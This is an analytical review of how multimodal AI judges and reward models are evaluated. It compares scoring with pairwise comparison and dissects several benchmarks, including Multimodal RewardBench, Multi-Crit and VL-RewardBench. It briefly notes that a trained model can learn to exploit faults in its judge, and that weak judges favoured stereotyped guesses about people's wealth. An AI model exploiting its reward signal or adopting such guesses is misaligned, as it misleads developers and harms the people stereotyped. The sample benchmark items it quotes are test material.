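A correlation of 0.490 and an accuracy of 77.3% measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. One way to compare them is to put both on a scale where guessing gets 0 and perfect agreement gets 1. On that scale, GPT-4V gets 0.49 for scoring, 0.55 for pairs without ties, 0.45 for pairs with ties and 0.45 for ranking, so the large gap between comparing and the other formats almost disappears.

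This conversion is not quite fair either, because a correlation is not a share of correct verdicts. If the judge's and the humans' scores both followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.49 would mean that they ordered two random answers the same way about 66% of the time. That is well below 77.3%, which favours the original conclusion. But real scores from 1 to 5 don't follow a bell curve, and two random answers usually belong to different questions.

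A better test has the same judge score and compare the same pairs of answers. The judge scores each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score counts as its preference. Researchers then check both this preference and the judge's direct comparison against the same human label. The published results of *MLLM-as-a-Judge* can't be used for this test because no answer appears in both the scoring group and the pair group.

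Li, Qu and colleagues tested both scoring and direct comparison on pairs of edited images. Their judge was Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model. Scoring each image from 0 to 10, it gave the better image the higher score in 58.3% of pairs, tied the two in 23.5% and gave the worse image the higher score in 18.2%. When it compared the two images directly, it was right 83.7% of the time.

The gap between comparison and scoring depends on how ties are treated. Scoring is 58.3% accurate if ties count as errors, about 70% if they are broken at random, and 76% if they are excluded. Comparison is more accurate in all three cases, but breaking ties at random instead of counting them as errors removes nearly half of the 25-point gap.

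Comparing also beat scoring for two other small open models on the same pairs, and it improved Qwen3-VL 8B's results on generated images (from 49.1% to 60.5%) and videos (from 57.0% to 61.5%). One exception was a model that its developers had already trained as a reward model, which did slightly worse on the edited images when comparing (73.3%) than when scoring (75.0%).

Li, Qu and colleagues also repeated each test five times and converted the scores into preferences before measuring consistency. On the edited images, Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.58 for scoring and 0.71 for comparing. This is better evidence than the six repeats with GPT-4V that comparing is more consistent than scoring, though it comes from a single small judge.

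They also ranked seven image editors. Rankings based on scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.36 with LMArena, a public leaderboard built from users' pairwise votes, while rankings based on comparisons reached 0.86. But the scores came from GPT-4.1 and the comparisons from Qwen3-VL 8B, so the model differed as well as the format. LMArena's use of pairwise votes may also favour rankings based on comparisons.

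### Ties in comparisons

Ties are also a problem when judges compare images in pairs. When Li, Qu and colleagues let Qwen3-VL 8B call ties, it did so on almost 40% of the pairs where people saw a clear winner, and its accuracy on those pairs was 54.9%. When they made it choose a winner, accuracy rose to 83.9%. If its other verdicts stayed the same, it must have picked the right image in about three quarters of the pairs it had called ties. The model often called a tie when it could have identified the better image.

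Forcing a choice is a problem when two answers are equally good. With the tie option, the judge recognized 65.4% of the pairs that people had called ties. A judge that must choose cannot recognize any ties in a single pass, so Li, Qu and colleagues repeat the comparison with the answers in swapped order and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. Zhang and colleagues did the same with GPT-4V.

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, found the same trade-off in much stronger judges. They planted errors in copies of good answers and images, then tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. With a plain prompt and written answers, the judges gave the faulty copy the same score as the original in 32% to 44% of cases. In direct comparisons, they failed to choose the original in only 13% to 23%. The scoring figures slightly understate the failures,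 because a judge that scored the faulty copy higher would not count as having missed the error.

Asking the judges to grade separate, named criteria narrowed the gap. They then missed fewer errors, between 25% and 33% when scoring and between 12% and 16% when comparing.

Khan and colleagues also made harmless changes, such as rewording an answer without changing its meaning. The scores stayed the same in 43% to 50% of these cases, but the pairwise verdicts were unaffected in only 13% to 18%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a harmless change affected the comparison almost as often as a real error did (85.4% versus 86.9%). Seeing two answers side by side makes a judge more sensitive to differences, including ones that don't matter. This helps when one answer is known to be worse, but it produces false preferences between equally good answers.

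### Where comparing has no clear advantage

Ianaro and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Chen and colleagues. They report that 7-billion-parameter judges seem competent when scoring picture sequences but do very poorly at telling a correct sequence from a shuffled one. LLaVA-Critic's scores, for example, had a correlation of up to 0.46 with human scores, but its accuracy on pairs with planted errors was between 43% and 63%, depending on the prompt.

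These numbers have the same weakness as the original claim, because they compare a correlation with an accuracy. Ianaro and colleagues note that the judges tended to give similar, fairly high scores to correct and shuffled sequences. Converting those scores into preferences would probably have produced many ties, so the experiment doesn't show that scoring works better, though it does show that comparison can't help much if the judge doesn't detect the relevant difference, here the order of the pictures.

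Evidence from text-only judges is mixed too. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) converts scores into preferences on the same pairs and finds no significant difference between scoring and direct comparison. Many of the models gave every reply the same score, which made every pair a tie and reduced their agreement with people to a kappa of zero. But when a model did vary its scores, they could agree with people more closely than its direct comparisons did. On coherence, Qwen 2.5 72B reached a kappa of 0.35 from its scores and 0.25 from direct comparison.

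A compromise is to show the judge both answers and ask it to score each one. In *MENLO* (2025), a text-only study of answers in 47 languages, this improved the accuracy of the resulting preferences by up to 18 points over scoring each answer alone. It also helped more than showing the judge three graded examples. A competing answer seems to give the judge a reference point that a written scale doesn't.

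### Judges trained for one format

A critic trained to score single answers can outperform one trained to compare two, the reverse of the usual order. On VL-RewardBench, Li and colleagues tested a version of LLaVA-Critic of each kind, both built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The scoring critic reached 52.9% and the comparing critic 47.4%, against 38.2% for the model before this training. The scoring critic's lead was largest on hallucinations, at 9.1 points, but the comparing critic did better on reasoning, with 60.0%.

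This result suggests that comparing is not always better than scoring, but it is weak evidence that scoring is better. Both critics were close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the figures cover only the items from which the researchers could extract a score.

The choice of test items may also have favoured the scoring critic. Li and colleagues selected the hallucination and general pairs because four small models had consistently got them wrong when comparing the two answers. One of those models was closely related to the model both critics were built on. A critic that also compares answers may make the same mistakes, while one that scores them separately may avoid some of them. The comparing critic did better on the reasoning pairs, which did not go through this filter. That is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

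The training method also affects how well a judge trained on single images can compare two. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to give verdicts on single images, then asked it to choose between two. They measured its performance with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both missed cases and false alarms. The untrained model scored 73.1 at choosing the safer image. A version trained to reproduce the human labels directly scored only 49.4, although it had become much better at judging the safety of single images. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 82.2.

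A judge can therefore lose its ability to compare while it learns to score, but this isn't inevitable. The reinforcement learning version kept that ability. However, it also wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reasoning or the training method was responsible.

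## What counts as the better answer: correctness, preference and separate criteria

Each accuracy figure above depends on a human label that marks one answer as better, and "better" can mean several things. With a correctness label, the chosen answer is right and the rejected one is wrong. With a preference label, both answers are right or both are wrong, and people liked one more. With a criterion label, one answer is better in one named respect, such as factual accuracy or brevity, but may be worse in others.

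*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which these labels conflict. A user asks whether a picture of several vehicles contains more green buses than blue school buses. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash both correctly say yes. The first is short and only counts the two kinds of bus. The second goes through the vehicles one by one, but wrongly reports that there is no school bus of any colour. A correctness label based on the final answer can't separate them. Human annotators preferred the second answer for its use of visual detail and reflection, and the first for its factual accuracy and efficiency. Which answer is better overall depends on how much weight the rater gives each criterion.

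### How Multimodal RewardBench was built up from several kinds of label

Multimodal RewardBench has 5,211 preference pairs in six areas: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. For the two general areas, Yasunaga and colleagues used everyday instructions about images and requests for detailed captions. They collected answers to each prompt from two models picked at random from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 90B, Molmo 7B and Aria.

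Three expert annotators then decided whether each answer was correct and which of the two was better. If the majority found only one answer correct, the pair went into general correctness, and the correct answer was labeled as chosen. If the majority found both correct or both incorrect, the pair went into general preference, and the answer the majority judged better was labeled as chosen. The researchers dropped pairs when all three annotators disagreed on the comparison or when the majority saw no difference.

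Under these rules, correctness outranks everything else, so a dull but correct caption beats a vivid one with a major error. Style matters only when two answers are equally correct. Some preference pairs consist of two incorrect answers.

The knowledge pairs use exam questions from 30 college subjects. One model answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step, and the researchers selected one answer with the right result and one with a wrong result. Because both came from the same model, a judge could not pick out the correct one by differences in style between models. Yasunaga and colleagues discarded the 20% of questions on which all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. The mathematics pairs follow the same procedure.

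Experts in each subject then checked the reasoning in the answers that reached the right result. They found flaws in about 40% of these answers. The researchers removed those too, which left roughly half of the original questions. Using an answer key alone would therefore have labelled many badly reasoned answers as the better ones.

The remaining labels come from existing datasets. The coding pairs use reference code, the short visual questions use their answer keys, and the safety pairs use two datasets on social bias and hateful memes. The experts labelled 2,421 of the 5,211 pairs (46%), although the paper describes the whole benchmark as expert-annotated.

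### Getting experts to agree

In early trials, all three experts gave the same yes-or-no verdict on correctness for only 61% of answers. Some marked answers down over details that nobody could settle from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Yasunaga and colleagues rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors of vision, reasoning or knowledge. They also told annotators to count major omissions, so that a caption like "this is a photo of a person" would fail even though it is true.

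Unanimous agreement then rose to 75%, compared with the 25% expected if three people answered at random. If half of the answers were correct, this corresponds to a rise in Fleiss' kappa from 0.48 to 0.67. The rate of "non-disagreement" about which answer was better also rose, from 63% to 75%.

Part of this improvement comes from narrowing the question. "Correct" in this benchmark means free of major errors and omissions, so an answer with a small mistake can count as correct. The definition is reasonable, but a judge that applies a stricter one will lose points.

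### Results by category

Yasunaga and colleagues tested eight judges, accessing the commercial models in December 2024. The table shows the three best and one of the weakest.

| Category | Pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 623 | 62.6% | 63.5% | 62.6% | 57.8% |
| General preference | 654 | 67.8% | 67.7% | 69.0% | 65.8% |
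| Knowledge | 630 | 73.9% | 66.3% | 72.0% | 55.5% |
| Mathematics | 514 | 68.6% | 68.9% | 67.6% | 50.6% |
| Coding | 582 | 65.1% | 55.5% | 62.1% | 51.7% |
| Social bias | 508 | 76.8% | 94.5% | 74.8% | 20.9% |
| Toxic memes | 500 | 60.6% | 58.2% | 58.8% | 50.4% |
| Short visual questions | 1,200 | 85.6% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 55.8% |
| All pairs | 5,211 | 72.0% | 72.0% | 71.5% | 52.4% |

The three best judges have almost the same overall score, but their strengths differ. Gemini's tie for first place depends on the social-bias pairs. Without the two safety categories, it would score 70.9%, compared with 72.7% for Claude and 72.6% for GPT-4o.

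All eight judges did better on general preference than on general correctness, which is surprising because preference seems more subjective. Disagreement among the experts is unlikely to explain the low correctness scores, because with the final instructions an individual expert agreed with the majority on about 92% of answers, far above the judges' 63%.

The instructions to the judge may be partly responsible. They list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, without putting accuracy first, and they are the same for every category. A judge could detect an error and still choose the faulty answer because it is stronger on the other criteria, and the score would be the same as if the judge had missed the error.

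Preference may also be easier to guess from the text alone. The preference example that Yasunaga and colleagues print compares two captions of a bunch of carrots, and the chosen caption is about 50% longer than the rejected one. Llama 3.2 11B came within about 3 points of GPT-4o on preference but trailed it by 31 points on short visual questions. The gap may be smaller on preference because weak models can pick up on length and polish, but the published results don't test this.

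The scalar reward model from *Omni-Reward* showed the opposite pattern. It scored 71.3% on general correctness, higher than any judge in the table, but only 58.4% on general preference. A large part of its training data came from a dataset designed to reduce hallucinations, which may explain the difference. Correctness and preference are evidently separate skills, and averaging the two scores would hide this.

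### Why weak judges fell to 20% on social bias

Each social-bias item pairs a photograph of a person with a question that can't be answered from the photograph, such as whether the person is rich or poor. The chosen answer is always "unclear", and the rejected answer is a guess, such as "poor". Llama 3.2 11B picked the chosen answer 20.9% of the time and LLaVA-1.5 13B 20.1%. These scores are far below 50%, which means that both judges consistently preferred the unfounded answer.

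The judges may have shared the stereotype, or they may have treated "unclear" as an unhelpful reply to a question that offered two options. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a model rewarded by such a judge would learn to guess people's wealth or occupation from their appearance.

Yasunaga and colleagues suggest that models can do worse than chance on such tasks unless they are large enough to overcome the initial mistake. Llama 3.2 90B reached 52.0%, which is no better than guessing.

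A high score is hard to interpret too. "Unclear" is always the right choice, so a judge that favoured it for every question about a person would score 100%. Gemini's 94.5% therefore doesn't show that Gemini can distinguish unanswerable questions from ones the photograph answers. Testing that would require items where "unclear" is the wrong answer.

### Judging a short answer amounts to answering the question

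One of the short visual questions asks which US state a picture shows and gives four options. The chosen answer is just "C" and the rejected answer is just "D". They contain no explanation to check or style to compare, so the judge has to work out the answer itself.

Judging is still easier than answering the original question, because the judge only has to choose between two of the four options listed. Suppose a model knows the answer to 74.4% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It would get 74.4 + 25.6/4 = 80.8% right when answering directly, and 74.4 + 25.6/2 = 87.2% when choosing between the right answer and one wrong one, which matches the score of Gemini and GPT-4o.

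For the memes, the question is whether a meme is mean, and the two answers are "yes" and "no". Judging the answers is therefore the same task as answering the question, so Claude's 60.6% measures how well it detects hateful memes. It is little evidence of how well Claude would evaluate someone else's explanation of why a meme is hateful.

Short answers make up 42% of the benchmark, counting the social-bias items. Leaving them out lowers the three best judges' scores from about 72% to between 64% and 68%. For a developer who needs a judge for long answers, the lower range is more informative than the overall score.

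### The missing memes

The published benchmark is smaller than the one behind these scores. Yasunaga and colleagues left out the memes because they come from a dataset with a restrictive licence, Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge and dataset for research on harmful multimodal content* (2020), which uses images licensed from Getty Images. According to *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), only 4,711 of the 5,211 pairs are available, so new overall scores are comparable with the original ones only after recalculation.

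Dropping the memes raises the best judges' scores because memes were one of their hardest categories. On the remaining pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 73.4%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73.2% and GPT-4o 72.8%.

The difference is small, but it affects close comparisons. *Omni-Reward* describes its scalar model as matching Claude, listing the model at 70.5%, with the meme column blank, and Claude at the original 72.0%. When both are scored on the same pairs, the gap is 2.7 points instead of 1.5.

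### Separate labels for separate criteria

Yasunaga and colleagues give each pair a single label. *Multi-Crit*, by Xiong and colleagues (CVPR 2026), has a separate label for each of several criteria. It contains 299 open-ended prompts, such as captions and questions from real users, and 126 reasoning prompts. The criteria for open-ended answers are completeness, visual grounding (how well the answer refers to what is visible), factual accuracy, expressiveness and clarity. For reasoning, they are visual grounding, logic, factual accuracy, exploration of alternatives and efficiency.

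The researchers started with 3,538 pairs of answers from 11 models. They mostly kept pairs whose answers were similar in length, and for reasoning they kept only pairs in which both final answers were right or both were wrong. They also removed pairs if three strong judges agreed on which answer was better overall.

Nine doctoral students in computer science labelled the remaining 707 pairs. Three of them judged each pair, one criterion at a time, and wrote a short justification. Agreement between two annotators, measured by kappa, averaged 0.72 for open-ended answers and 0.81 for reasoning. The researchers kept a label only if all three annotators chose the same answer, or two did and the third called a tie. This left 1,425 labels on 425 pairs, or about 3.4 per pair.

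The criteria conflict on 315 of the 425 pairs (74%), with one answer better on one criterion and the other better on another. The final selection favoured pairs with conflicts, so this share doesn't reflect how often they occur naturally. The most common conflicts are between factual accuracy and either completeness or expressiveness, and between exploration and efficiency. A longer, more colourful answer has more room for mistakes, and considering alternatives takes more words.

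### Measuring whether a judge follows the criterion

The judge receives one criterion at a time, with instructions to ignore everything else, and must choose an answer. Besides accuracy on each criterion, Xiong and colleagues report three measures:

- **Pluralistic accuracy** is the share of pairs on which the judge is right on every criterion.
- **Trade-off sensitivity** is the share of pairs with a conflict on which the judge gives different verdicts for at least two conflicting criteria, whether or not those verdicts are right.
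- **Conflict matching rate** is the share of conflicting pairs of criteria on which the judge gets both right.

Suppose people prefer answer A for completeness and answer B for accuracy and clarity, while the judge picks A for completeness, B for accuracy and A for clarity. The judge fails the item on pluralistic accuracy because it got one of the three criteria wrong. It passes on trade-off sensitivity because it did not choose the same answer for every criterion. In people's preferences, completeness conflicts with both accuracy and clarity. The judge resolved only the conflict with accuracy correctly, so it matched one of two.

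Random guessing gives a different score on each measure. A judge that flips a coin for every criterion would match 25% of conflicts and be right on every criterion for roughly 10% of pairs. With three criteria, it would pass on trade-off sensitivity 75% of the time, because three coin flips all come out the same only 25% of the time. A judge that always picks the same answer in a pair on every criterion would score zero on both conflict measures.

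| Judge | Open-ended: each criterion | Open-ended: all criteria | Open-ended: conflicts | Reasoning: each criterion | Reasoning: all criteria | Reasoning: conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 32.8% | 43.1% | 80.9% | 53.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 29.8% | 38.5% | 77.4% | 45.2% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 31.4% | 44.9% | 69.8% | 41.3% | 55.2% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 65.1% | 30.4% | 33.7% | 69.8% | 37.3% | 47.7% |
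| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 54.4% | 9.4% | 17.3% | 55.3% | 16.7% | 25.6% |
| UnifiedReward 7B | 55.2% | 18.1% | 8.4% | 59.5% | 11.9% | 13.2% |

Xiong and colleagues emphasize that even o4-mini, the best of 25 judges, was right on every criterion for only 32.8% of open-ended pairs. That figure is low mostly because it requires a judge to be right on all the criteria at once. A judge that is right 69.7% of the time on each of 3.3 independent criteria would get them all right about 30% of the time.

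A judge can score nearly as high as o4-mini in pluralistic accuracy on open-ended answers without following the criteria. The criteria don't conflict on 93 of the 299 open-ended pairs, so a judge that gave one overall verdict per pair and was right on all 93 would score 31.1%. Pluralistic accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a judge follows the criteria on open-ended answers. It works better on reasoning, where the same strategy would score at most 13.5%.

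Trade-off sensitivity measures how often a judge prefers different answers on different criteria when people do. The highest score on open-ended pairs was 68.9%, from Qwen3-VL 32B, so even that judge chose the same answer on every criterion in nearly a third of these pairs. This resembles the halo effect, in which a human rater's good impression of one quality raises their ratings of the others.

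Judges with similar averages also differ a good deal on single criteria. On open-ended answers, the averages of GPT-5 and GPT-4o are about a point apart, but GPT-5 was right on 75.7% of the labels for factual accuracy and GPT-4o on 65.8%. For expressiveness, GPT-5 was right on 58.6% and GPT-4o on 76.2%. GPT-5 would therefore be the better choice for catching invented details, and GPT-4o for comparing stories.

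### One criterion at a time, or all at once

Judging each criterion separately takes three or four model calls per pair. Xiong and colleagues also tried putting all the criteria in one prompt, with instructions to treat each independently. GPT-4o's conflict matching rate fell from 44.9% to 26.4% on open-ended answers and from 55.2% to 34.5% on reasoning. For o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate fell by 10 to 12 points on reasoning and changed less on open-ended answers. GPT-5's rate rose by 5 points on both.

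One item shows how a judge's verdict on one criterion can affect its verdict on another. The user asks for a man's age as a single ten-year bracket and a description of his hair. The first answer gives "30s" but adds unsupported remarks about period clothing. The second has no unsupported details but gives "late 30s to early 40s", which is not a single bracket. When o4-mini judged each criterion separately, it correctly preferred the first answer for completeness and the second for factual accuracy. When it judged both at once, it preferred the first for both and counted the second answer's age range as a factual error.

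Training on overall preferences may strengthen this tendency. UnifiedReward 7B, a judge built on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, was slightly more accurate than that model on single criteria but matched only about half as many conflicts, far below the 25% expected from coin flips. That means it usually preferred the same answer whatever the criterion. R1-Reward, another judge built on the same model, did not show a comparable drop, so the effect depends on how developers train the judge.

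### Preferences in free text

A fixed list of criteria can't cover everything a user might want. In Omni-RewardBench, the benchmark from *Omni-Reward*, annotators wrote new criteria for each item. One prompt asks for a two-stanza poem about a photograph of two cats. The criterion is whether the first stanza vividly describes how the cats look and where they are, so the second stanza shouldn't affect the judgment.

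Three doctoral students, who were also authors of the paper, labelled which answer was better on each criterion or called a tie. The researchers discarded 23% of the items because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70. (A different benchmark also bears the name Omni-RewardBench, so a score under that name is ambiguous unless the paper is named too.)

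On the 528 pairs with an image and written answers, the best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was right 63.8% of the time with ties included. Without ties, it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 76.3%.

The researchers also tested what happens when a criterion conflicts with a judge's own preference. They asked each judge to compare the answers without a criterion, then split the items by whether that verdict matched the human label for the criterion. They then tested the judge again with the criterion in the prompt. Accuracy was lower on the mismatched items than on the matched ones, by 26.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

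This gap probably overstates how strongly the judges stick to their initial preferences. The mismatched items are by construction the ones the judge got wrong the first time. Some of those errors may come from misreading the image or the answers, which the judge is likely to do again. To isolate the effect of preference, researchers could give the judge the same pair twice with opposing criteria, which is close to what the conflicts in Multi-Crit measure.

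### One overall label or several

The main argument for a single label is that most uses of a judge end in a single decision. A leaderboard ranks models, Best-of-N selects one response, and reinforcement learning uses one reward. Separate criteria only postpone the decision, because someone still has to choose their weights. In the bus example, each answer wins on two criteria, so equal weights produce a tie, and slightly more weight on factual accuracy makes the short answer win.

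Separate labels also take a lot of human time. Annotating Multi-Crit took 289 hours, or about 12 minutes for each label in the final benchmark.

The argument for several labels is that a single label combines the criteria using hidden weights. If raters prefer a vivid caption with a small mistake, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to trade accuracy for style, even if nobody decided that it should. With separate labels, a developer can set the weights to suit the use, for example by putting accuracy first in a tool that describes images to blind users. Asking narrower questions also doesn't seem to reduce agreement between raters. The kappas for Multi-Crit are at least as high as the 0.67 implied for correctness in Multimodal RewardBench, although the raters and items were different.

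There is a strong case for a single correctness label when a question has one right answer, because clarity can't make up for a wrong result. The expert checks in Multimodal RewardBench show that this label should cover the reasoning as well as the result. Separate criteria are more informative for open-ended answers, and developers can still combine them into one reward.

Multi-Crit has no reasoning pairs in which only one final answer is right, so it can't show whether a judge would choose a wrong answer because it is elegantly explained. Multimodal RewardBench includes such pairs, but it can't show which qualities led a judge to its choice. Neither benchmark measures how often criteria conflict in ordinary use. A single label loses little information if conflicts are rare, but if they are common, training with two judges of the same overall accuracy could produce noticeably different models.

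## Hard pairs and errors of visual perception

A label marks the better of two answers but doesn't show how hard the difference is to spot. If most pairs in a benchmark are easy, all the good judges score above 95% and the benchmark can't separate them. Hard cases also matter in training, because a model can learn to exploit even a rare fault in its judge. Benchmark makers therefore look for hard pairs, and how they find them affects what the scores mean.

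VL-RewardBench is the clearest example. Li and colleagues released it in November 2024 and presented it at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in June 2025. Their results show that judges make surprising mistakes about what is in a picture. They also concluded that judges fail mainly at basic visual perception and do better at reasoning, but the results don't show this, because the researchers selected the perception and reasoning pairs in different ways.

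### Keeping the pairs that four small models get wrong

Li and colleagues used four small models to select pairs for a hard benchmark, on the assumption that a pair which confuses all four is hard for vision-language models in general. They decided against the more obvious method of keeping whatever the best current model gets wrong, because such a benchmark may be out of date as soon as a better model appears, and some of the failures will be specific to that one model.

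According to the slides that Li and colleagues showed at CVPR, the starting pool had about 100,000 preference pairs from five existing datasets. About 7,000 were general requests, mostly from WildVision, where users of an online demo vote for one of two answers. The rest came from three datasets about hallucination. In one of these, POVID, the makers created the rejected answers by adding errors to correct descriptions.

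The four small models were LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, each with 7 billion parameters. Each model judged every pair three times, with the answers in random order, and its verdict was the majority vote. All four models were wrong on 3,785 pairs, just under 4% of the pool. The researchers kept only these pairs.

A filter like this also keeps labelling mistakes. When a dataset marks the worse answer as chosen, four judges that correctly prefer the other answer all count as wrong. If 2% of the labels in the pool were wrong, up to 2,000 mislabelled pairs could pass the filter.

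Three of the authors therefore checked the 3,785 pairs by hand, and two more reviewed what was left. They removed pairs in which the chosen answer was worse or both answers were wrong, as well as pairs that differed only in style, had poor images or needed more than graduate-level knowledge. Each pair took about 65 seconds, or 68 hours for a single pass. Only 932 pairs remained. Three quarters of the pairs that all four models had got wrong were thus unsuitable as test items, so a set of "hard" pairs may consist largely of bad ones unless people check it.

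### The reasoning pairs

The other 318 pairs did not go through this filter. Li and colleagues started from 3,114 questions in MMMU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and MathVerse, which covers mathematics with diagrams. Both tests have answer keys but no pairs of answers, so GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the candidate answers. The researchers paired answers only if their lengths differed by less than 10%, which gave 1,204 pairs.

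GPT-4o then drafted a label for each pair, and the authors checked it against the answer key. A correct answer was preferred to an incorrect one. If both were correct, the answer with more complete and logical steps was preferred, and if both were wrong, the pair was discarded.

This procedure may favour GPT-4o, which wrote some of the answers and drafted all of the labels. Human reviewers can be swayed by a draft label when two correct answers are close. GPT-4o did score highest on these pairs, at 70.5%, 6 points ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but in a sample of 318, chance could also explain a lead of that size.

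### Results

Li and colleagues tested 16 judges. Each judge compared every pair five times in random order, and its majority verdict counted. The table shows 11 of the judges.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8% | 72.5% | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.8% | 59.6% | 58.4% | 55.3% |
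| Llama 3.2 90B | 42.6% | 57.3% | 61.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.4% | 55.0% | 62.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.7% | 34.5% | 58.2% | 44.8% |
| Molmo 72B | 33.9% | 42.3% | 54.9% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 38.1% | 32.8% | 58.0% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 56.6% | 42.8% |
| Molmo 7B | 31.1% | 31.8% | 56.2% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 31.6% | 19.1% | 51.1% | 33.9% |

All of these models date from 2024, a year before the scalar model in *BaseReward* averaged 75.6%. (For GPT-4o's overall accuracy, the abstract by Li and colleagues gives 65.4% and their results table 65.8%.)

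Scores vary far more on the filtered pairs than on the others. Across all 16 judges, accuracy ranges from 19.1% to 72.5% on hallucination but only from 51.1% to 70.5% on reasoning. The filter separated the judges as intended, but on general requests even the best judge did no better than chance.

### Why a judge can score far below 50%

Qwen2-VL 7B chose the right answer in fewer than one in five hallucination pairs, while random guessing would be right in about half. This doesn't mean that the model is worse than chance at judging ordinary answers.

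Suppose the better answer also looks better in 80% of pairs, and a judge is right on 90% of these pairs. In the other 20%, the wrong answer looks better, and the judge is right on only 15% of those. Its accuracy over all pairs is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 75%.

Suppose four judges of this kind each vote three times on every pair in the pool, and only the pairs that all four get wrong by majority vote are kept. If the votes are independent, each judge gets a plain pair wrong 2.8% of the time, so all four get it wrong less than once in a million times. All four get a misleading pair wrong 78% of the time. Almost every remaining pair is therefore misleading. A fifth judge of the same kind, still 75% accurate on the full pool, would get 15% of the remaining pairs right with one vote per pair and about 3% with a majority of five votes.

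A judge that guesses at random still scores 50% on the pairs left after filtering, because its verdicts don't depend on the pairs. A score far below 50% on such a set means that the judge shares the errors of the models used to filter it.

Qwen2-VL 7B was one of those models. It had already failed all 932 filtered pairs and would have failed them all again if its verdicts were perfectly repeatable, but it got about 22% of them right in the new test. The difference presumably comes from the random order of the answers, the two extra votes and some randomness in the model's output.

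The retest also rules out guessing as the explanation for the filter's results. If the four small models had guessed at random, all four would have been wrong on one pair in sixteen, or 6,250 out of 100,000, which is more than the filter kept. But a model that had only guessed wrong the first time would score about 50% on the retest, not 22%, so its errors must be largely systematic.

Two models that took no part in the filtering also failed on most of the hallucination pairs. Phi-3.5-Vision got 22.4% right and Pixtral 12B 25.9%, which gives some support to the assumption that small models fail together for a common reason. However, using Qwen2-VL 7B as a filter may have put Qwen2-VL 72B at a disadvantage. The 72B model trails Llama 3.2 90B by 24.5 points on the filtered hallucination pairs but by only 3.7 on reasoning.

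Not every filter lowers scores in this way. Multi-Crit dropped pairs on which three strong judges agreed, which removed the pairs that all three got wrong as well as the easy ones. Multimodal RewardBench 2 filters by a different rule.

### What happens on randomly drawn pairs

To check that the selection caused the low scores, Li and colleagues also drew pairs at random, with the same mix of tasks. The Gemini models scored above 95% on these pairs.

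Gemini 1.5 Pro errs much less often on ordinary comparisons than its score of 62.5% suggests. On random pairs, it was wrong less than one time in twenty. The 932 filtered pairs make up less than 1% of the original pool and were selected for their difficulty. VL-RewardBench is useful for comparing judges on difficult material, but anyone who wants to know how often a judge will err on their own data needs a random sample of it.

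The control also suggests that the reasoning pairs are harder than average, although small models weren't used to select them. These pairs make up a quarter of the benchmark. If their share of the control was the same, Gemini must have judged at least 80% of them correctly to pass 95% overall. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 64.2% on the final reasoning pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 58.4%. Matching the answers for length and discarding pairs by hand may have removed many of the easy cases.

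### Which errors the judges missed

While checking the filtered pairs, Li and colleagues tagged the kind of error in the rejected answer for 895 of the 932 pairs. The counting example below comes from the benchmark, and the others are illustrations.

| Error in the rejected answer | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A dog in a picture that contains no dog | 531 |
| Recognition of text, positions, scenes or faces | A misread shop sign | 184 |
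| Visual attribute | A red car described as blue | 69 |
| Counting | Two sinks where there are three | 60 |
| Other | | 51 |

In the counting example, the user asks how many sinks and mirrors there are in a public restroom. The chosen answer correctly gives three of each. The rejected one gives two sinks and four mirrors, and also mentions sensor taps and a row of hand dryers. Qwen2-VL 7B, Llama 3.2 90B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all preferred the rejected answer. Claude's explanation was that the rejected answer had the numbers right and gave more detail about the room.

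Existence errors dominate the list, but more than 90% of the pool came from datasets about hallucination, where invented objects are a common fault. We therefore can't infer from the proportions which errors judges miss most often in general use.

The researchers then measured how often six judges were wrong on each type: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and a large and a small version of both Qwen2-VL and Molmo. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 67.9% of the existence pairs. Qwen2-VL 7B was wrong on 80.9% of the recognition pairs and 74.1% of the counting pairs. On reasoning, the six judges' error rates averaged 41.8%.

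*VLRewardBench* (2025) concludes from this comparison that perception is the main bottleneck, and on its project page advises developers to improve visual perception first.

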